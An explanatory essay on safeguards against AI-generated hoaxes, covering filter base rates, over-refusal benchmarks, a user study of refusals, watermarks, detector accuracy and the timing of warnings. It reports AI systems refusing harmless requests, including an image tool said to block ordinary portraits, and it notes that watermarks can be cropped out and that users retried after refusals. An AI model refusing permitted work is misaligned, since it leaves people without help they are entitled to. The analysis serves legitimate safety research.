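A filter can be quite accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, if harmful requests are rare enough. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful. A filter catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a million requests, the result would be:

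| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Requests** | 100 | 999,900 |
| **Flagged by the filter** | 90 | 9,999 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are correct, so a developer that blocked every flagged request would refuse about 111 harmless requests for each harmful one.

A second filter with the same accuracy could recheck the flagged requests. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first filter's, 81 harmful and about 100 harmless requests would remain flagged, and 45% of the flags would be correct. But the two filters would probably make many of the same mistakes, because both would struggle with harmless requests that look suspicious.

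The example also favors the filter by assuming that harmful requests look different from harmless ones. If users asked for a picture like the burning gym, a flag would not help identify which of them meant to deceive anyone.

It is hard to say precisely how often models refuse harmless requests today. One common test, described in Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*, mixes harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar prompts that are unsafe. Six leading models got between 95% and 99% of the answers right, according to scores that the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with AI risks, took from a Stanford leaderboard in November 2025.

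These scores count both wrongful refusals and answers to unsafe prompts as mistakes, so they give only an upper limit on over-refusal. If half of the prompts were harmless and every mistake was a wrongful refusal, the over-refusal rates would range from 2% to 10%. The true rates were probably lower, since some of the mistakes may have been unsafe answers. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, and the Stanford lab now marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models well. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* describes a larger test of harmless but sensitive prompts, with toxic prompts in a separate set, which keeps wrongful refusals separate from other mistakes.

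The same scores are some evidence that models can refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. GPT-5 and Grok 4 both scored 0.97 on XSTest, which tests whether models answer harmless requests. On HarmBench, which includes requests for harassment and misinformation, GPT-5 scored 0.98 and Grok 4 scored 0.40. The scores cover six models, which is too few to establish a general rule.

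Safeguards may also be easier to get right for text models than for image tools. In July 2026, a subscriber to one of Google's AI services complained that it was blocking ordinary portraits made with Nano Banana Pro. The complaint, *Nano Banana Pro in Flow*, said the tool would make a portrait of a smiling woman but not one of a smiling woman holding a notebook, and that it refused to show a farmer in a wheat field. This is one person's account, and the cause may have been a fault rather than a policy. But the same model had produced every false news scene in NewsGuard's test seven months earlier, so a tool that is too lenient about hoaxes can evidently still block harmless images.

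### How people take a refusal

Refusals are less of a drawback if people don't mind them much. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the United States rate a chatbot's replies to harmless-looking questions. They gave each participant a benign reason for asking some questions and a harmful reason for asking others. For a question about classic jokes, the benign reason was to compile a light-hearted book, and the harmful one was to find jokes that could offend particular groups.

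Each reply was a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a refusal that suggested something else, a partial answer that gave general information without usable detail, or a complete answer. Participants liked complete answers best, whatever their reason for asking. Flat refusals hurt their opinion of the chatbot most, more than twice as much as partial answers did.

The reason for asking had almost no effect on the ratings overall, but when the chatbot refused, participants with a harmful reason reacted more negatively than those with a benign one. This is uncertain evidence about real pranksters, because the participants were playing a part and lost nothing if the chatbot refused. Someone who has already promised his friends a funny picture may be more annoyed by a refusal and more willing to try another tool.

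Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should put more effort into how models refuse and less into detecting intent. This approach is attractive for hoaxes because developers can't see the user's intent. An image tool could give a partial answer by drawing the stranger on the sofa as an obvious cartoon or printing "AI-generated" across the picture. The charity could still use the picture for a first draft of its poster, and the teenager's mother would be less likely to call the police.

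For careless users, partial answers could be worse than refusals. In the experiment, a partial answer was deliberately vague and gave no sign that anything was missing. The treasurer might mistake such an answer about the fire rules for a complete one, whereas after a refusal he would at least go back to the rules. A partial answer should therefore state that it is partial, even if that makes people like it less.

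Developers' training methods may discourage partial answers. In tests, nine language models gave partial answers less often than other kinds of refusal. Reward models, which score a model's answers during training, often ranked partial answers lowest.

### Watermarks and provenance data

Once a picture exists, the next safeguards are marks that identify it as AI-generated. They come in three forms:

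- A visible watermark is a logo or caption on the picture. Sora's moved around the frame, and Nano Banana Pro's sits in the bottom left corner.
- An invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a pattern of tiny changes that the generator makes to the picture. People can't see it, but a matching program can detect it.
- Provenance data is a record attached to the file. The company signs it with a secret key, so other people's software can check where it came from and whether anyone has changed it. C2PA is the main industry standard.

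Viewers can read a visible watermark without software, but people can crop it out or remove it, as NewsGuard found with both Sora and Nano Banana Pro. An invisible watermark is harder to lose by accident, but Chomnalez and Rubinson point out that people who see a picture may have no program that can read the watermark. Provenance data holds the most detail but is the easiest to lose, since a screenshot creates a new file without the record.

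All three show how someone made a picture, not whether it is misleading. The superhero portraits of candidates and the fake wolf would carry the same mark. A missing mark also proves little, because many generators don't add one and most misleading pictures on X are real photographs with false captions.

OpenAI told NewsGuard that it also keeps search tools that can trace a video back to Sora "with high accuracy". Such a tool could help police find out who made a picture like the one of the Lancaster bridge. It would help a controller decide whether to stop a train only if the company could answer within minutes.

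A hidden mark helps most viewers only if somebody reads it and shows them a label. The fake portraits of the Middlesbrough police officers contained one, and people still shared them as real. EU law doesn't require platforms to display such marks.

Even a platform that labelled every marked picture would miss the many hoaxes sent in private messages. When a teenager messages his mother a fake picture of a stranger on the sofa, only the messaging app or the phone itself could warn her. The app could protect the family's privacy by running the check for the mark on her phone, without sending the picture to the company.

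### How well detectors work

A detector looks for signs of AI in the picture itself, so it doesn't depend on the generator adding a mark. Chrysidis and colleagues, whose study of posts with Community Notes also measured how often AI images go viral, tested six detection systems on about 21,700 images from those posts. Half were AI-generated, and the rest were real pictures with misleading captions. Three of the systems were specialised detectors, and the other three were general AI models that can look at pictures:

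| System | AI images it caught | Real images it wrongly flagged | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SPAI** (specialised) | 41% | 25% | 58% |
| **RINE** (specialised) | 53% | 31% | 61% |
| **B-Free** (specialised) | 53% | 28% | 62% |
| **Gemma 3 27B** (general) | 70% | 31% | 70% |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** (general) | 52% | 21% | 66% |
| **GPT-5-mini** (general) | 55% | 15% | 70% |

Guessing at random would be correct 50% of the time, so the best systems were well short of reliable. They also did worse on newer images. RINE caught 75% of the AI images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025, while Gemma 3 fell from 82% to 62%. They wrongly flagged a fairly steady share of real images, so the main problem was that new generators leave fewer visible faults.

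The detectors may perform slightly better than these figures suggest. Chrysidis and colleagues used the notes and a language model to decide which images were AI-generated, and when they checked samples by hand, they disagreed with about 9% of the AI labels. A detector that classified those images correctly would have been marked wrong. This can't account for most of the mistakes, though, and it doesn't obviously explain the decline.

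Most pictures online aren't AI-generated, so a detector's flags are less reliable than they look in the table. In the Canadian election sample, about 6.6% of images were probably AI-generated. At that rate, GPT-5-mini would catch 36 of the 66 AI images in every 1,000 pictures and wrongly flag 141 of the 934 real ones, so only about one flag in five would be correct. If a platform labelled pictures on this basis, people would soon learn to ignore the labels.

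The detector that Livernoche and colleagues used in Canada did far better in its own test than in their study, which suggests that a good score on one collection of pictures does not guarantee a good score on another. Officials buying a detector should ask how it performs on recent pictures like the ones the public sends in.

All six systems in the table are also less accurate than the imaginary tool in the bridge example, and even that tool wasn't good enough to justify letting the trains run.

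Ordinary people may ask a chatbot whether a video is real. NewsGuard removed the watermarks from 20 Sora videos and asked three chatbots about them. Grok failed to recognise them as AI-generated in 95% of the tests, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%. ChatGPT and Sora come from the same company, so a chatbot may not recognise videos made with its own developer's tools. OECD's *AI Chatbots Fail to Detect AI-Generated Videos, Enabling Misinformation Spread* (2026) adds that the chatbots sometimes confirmed invented events as real, so someone who checked a video this way could end up more confident in it than someone who hadn't checked.

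### Whether warnings arrive in time

A visible label can also fail. Rubinson and Chomnalez found three Sora videos posted in October 2025 as evidence of police detaining and pepper-spraying protesters. The videos drew millions of views, and many users seemed to believe them even though they still had their "Sora" watermark. Some viewers may not have noticed the mark, and others may not have known that Sora was an AI tool. The label "AI-generated" would have been clearer than a product name, and the experiments with humour labels suggest that clear wording can work.

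Wojcik and colleagues (cited by Chrysidis and colleagues) reported that in the pilot of X's Community Notes, people who saw a note on a misleading post were 25–34% less likely to like or repost it. Chuai and colleagues found that engagement with misleading posts did not fall significantly after X introduced the notes to everyone, probably because the notes appeared too late.

AI videos are online longer than most before anyone writes a first note on them. In Chrysidis and colleagues' data, the median delay was 11.3 hours, compared with 9.1 hours for real footage with a false caption. Raters agreed more often about AI videos than about other kinds, but they reached agreement on only about 36% of the AI videos that had notes.

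An invented example shows how these delays reduce a label's effect. Suppose a video gets half of its reposts in the first 12 hours, and a note then appears and cuts further reposting by 30%. The note prevents 15% of the video's total reposts. If only 36% of such videos get a note, the average reduction across all of them is about 5%. A label with the same effect that appeared on every video from the start would prevent 30%.

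A platform could avoid the delay by warning people before they post. A general accuracy prompt doesn't identify which pictures are fake, but a platform that found a watermark could tell the user that a portrait of a dead police officer was AI-generated. This should help careless sharers more than a general prompt would, because many of them would presumably not want to post a stranger's face in a tribute. The warning wouldn't stop the person who made the portrait.

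Image and video generators could also slow people down by refusing requests. The Sora test gives a rough idea of how much. A user who gave up after one refusal would have failed to get 45% of the videos, and one who made three attempts would have failed to get 20%. But the analysts were following a plan, so the test can't show how many ordinary users would have given up. If half had stopped after one refusal and the rest had made up to three attempts, Sora would still have produced 67.5% of the videos.

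A warning at that point could be much less restrictive than a refusal. Before adding the stranger to the sofa, the tool might mention that similar pictures had led parents to call the police. Some pranksters don't expect that, as the Singapore landscaper said of his crocodile. The warning would delay the charity by only two seconds, so it would be worth having even if it deterred only a small share of pranksters. It might also give a few people the idea of provoking a call to the police. A developer could check for this by showing the warning to half of the users and comparing what the two groups did next.

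### Matching the safeguard to the user

Different users need safeguards at different points, and the best choice depends on who knows that something is false:

| Who might cause harm | Where a safeguard fits best | Why |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone who asks for a sexualised image of a colleague** | Refusal by the tool | The harm is clear from the request, and a label would come too late |
| **A prankster with a realistic hoax** | An invisible mark, with a warning to whoever receives the picture | He won't label it himself, and his request looks harmless |
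| **A satirist** | A visible label inside the video | She wants people to know it is fake, and the label can travel with copies |
| **Someone about to share a fake as real** | A specific warning before posting | He would often stop if he knew |
| **Someone relying on a chatbot's answer** | Sources beside each claim | He doesn't know that anything needs checking |
| **Someone delegating to an agent** | Approval before actions that are hard to undo | The damage may happen while nobody is watching |

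Safeguards built for capable adversaries also stop casual users who want the same thing. A model that refuses a skilled attacker instructions for a weapon will also refuse a bored teenager who simply asks for them. The AILuminate results fit this, since systems did better against plain requests than against deliberate attacks.

Safeguards against one kind of harm don't protect against others. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 on a test of requests involving self-harm and abuse. A month later, Google's image generator illustrated all 30 false claims in NewsGuard's test. Making Gemini harder to attack would not have prevented those images, because they could be produced without an attack.

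Some safeguards that do little against adversaries could still work well against casual users. A team that tests watermarks only against propagandists may decide that they are hardly worth having, because a propagandist can choose an open-weight generator that doesn't add one. But a teenager who fakes a picture of a strange man on the sofa to prank his mother will probably use whatever generator is already on his phone and send the picture within a minute. If her phone could read the watermark, she would know the picture was fake before she dialled 999.
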